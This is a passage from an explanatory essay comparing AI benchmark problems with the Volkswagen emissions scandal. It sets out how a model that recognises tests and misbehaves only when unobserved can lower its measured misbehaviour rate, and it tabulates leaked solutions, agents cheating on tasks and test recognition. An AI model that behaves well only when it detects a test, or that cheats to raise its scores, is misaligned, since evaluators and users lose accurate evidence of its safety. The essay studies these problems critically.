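- measured rate = 10% × share of tests it fails to recognise

An AI model might misbehave in 10 per cent of cases when it does not recognise a test, and never when it does. If it recognises 80 per cent of the tests, the evaluator measures a misbehaviour rate of 2 per cent. If the next version recognises 95 per cent, the measured rate falls to 0.5 per cent, although users are no safer. A falling rate can therefore mean better behaviour or better recognition of tests, and the evaluator needs other evidence to tell which.

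### How far the comparison with Volkswagen holds

Each of these cases partly resembles Volkswagen's. The table compares who intended the result to be inaccurate, who benefited, who took the measurement and whether outsiders could check it.

| Case | Who intended the gap | Who gained | Who produced the reading | Could an outsider repeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | engineers and managers | the company, perhaps some buyers | the company and official laboratories | yes, but the official test gave the same low reading |
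| Best of many versions | the developer, at least in part | the developer | public voters | only for versions the developer released |
| Leaked solutions | possibly nobody | the developer | often the developer | yes, but the leak inflates the repeat too |
| Cheating by agents | possibly nobody | the developer, if nobody checks | the developer or an outside tester | yes, with the tasks and records |
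| Test recognition | possibly nobody | the developer | the developer or an outside tester | yes, but the system may recognise the repeat too |

Repeating a test exactly won't reveal that a model has seen leaked solutions or recognizes the test, just as repeating the emissions test wouldn't reveal Volkswagen's cheating, so outsiders need new problems or different conditions. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private to stop developers from training on them, but this also prevents other researchers from fully checking its figures. Even with public benchmarks, developers often publish too little about their set-up for anyone to compare two scores fairly, as Marie (2026) complains in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*. Ganhotra proposes that every leaderboard publish its audits, its checks for leaks and a second score on the cleaner problems.

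The comparison with Volkswagen fails most clearly on intention, because Volkswagen's engineers and managers knew what their software was for. An AI developer can train a system to get high scores without wanting it to cheat, and the system may still learn to do so because cheating raised its score. "Cheating" here describes the system's behavior and leaves open whether it had anything like a motive.

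This difference also makes the cause harder to find. Contag and colleagues found Volkswagen's distance bands in the code. A trained system has no such bands, because its behaviour depends on a vast number of numerical settings that training adjusted automatically.

Legal definitions that depend on purpose would be hard to apply to an AI system that learned by itself to recognise tests. Its developer could truthfully say that nobody had the purpose that the English High Court requires for a defeat device. The European court's approach, which depends more on effects, would be easier to apply.

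Once an audit has shown a developer that its system cheats or has seen the test answers, the developer can no longer claim not to know. It has to decide whether to correct the score or go on advertising it. Supervisors at Volkswagen faced a similar decision in 2012 and told their engineers to destroy the evidence.
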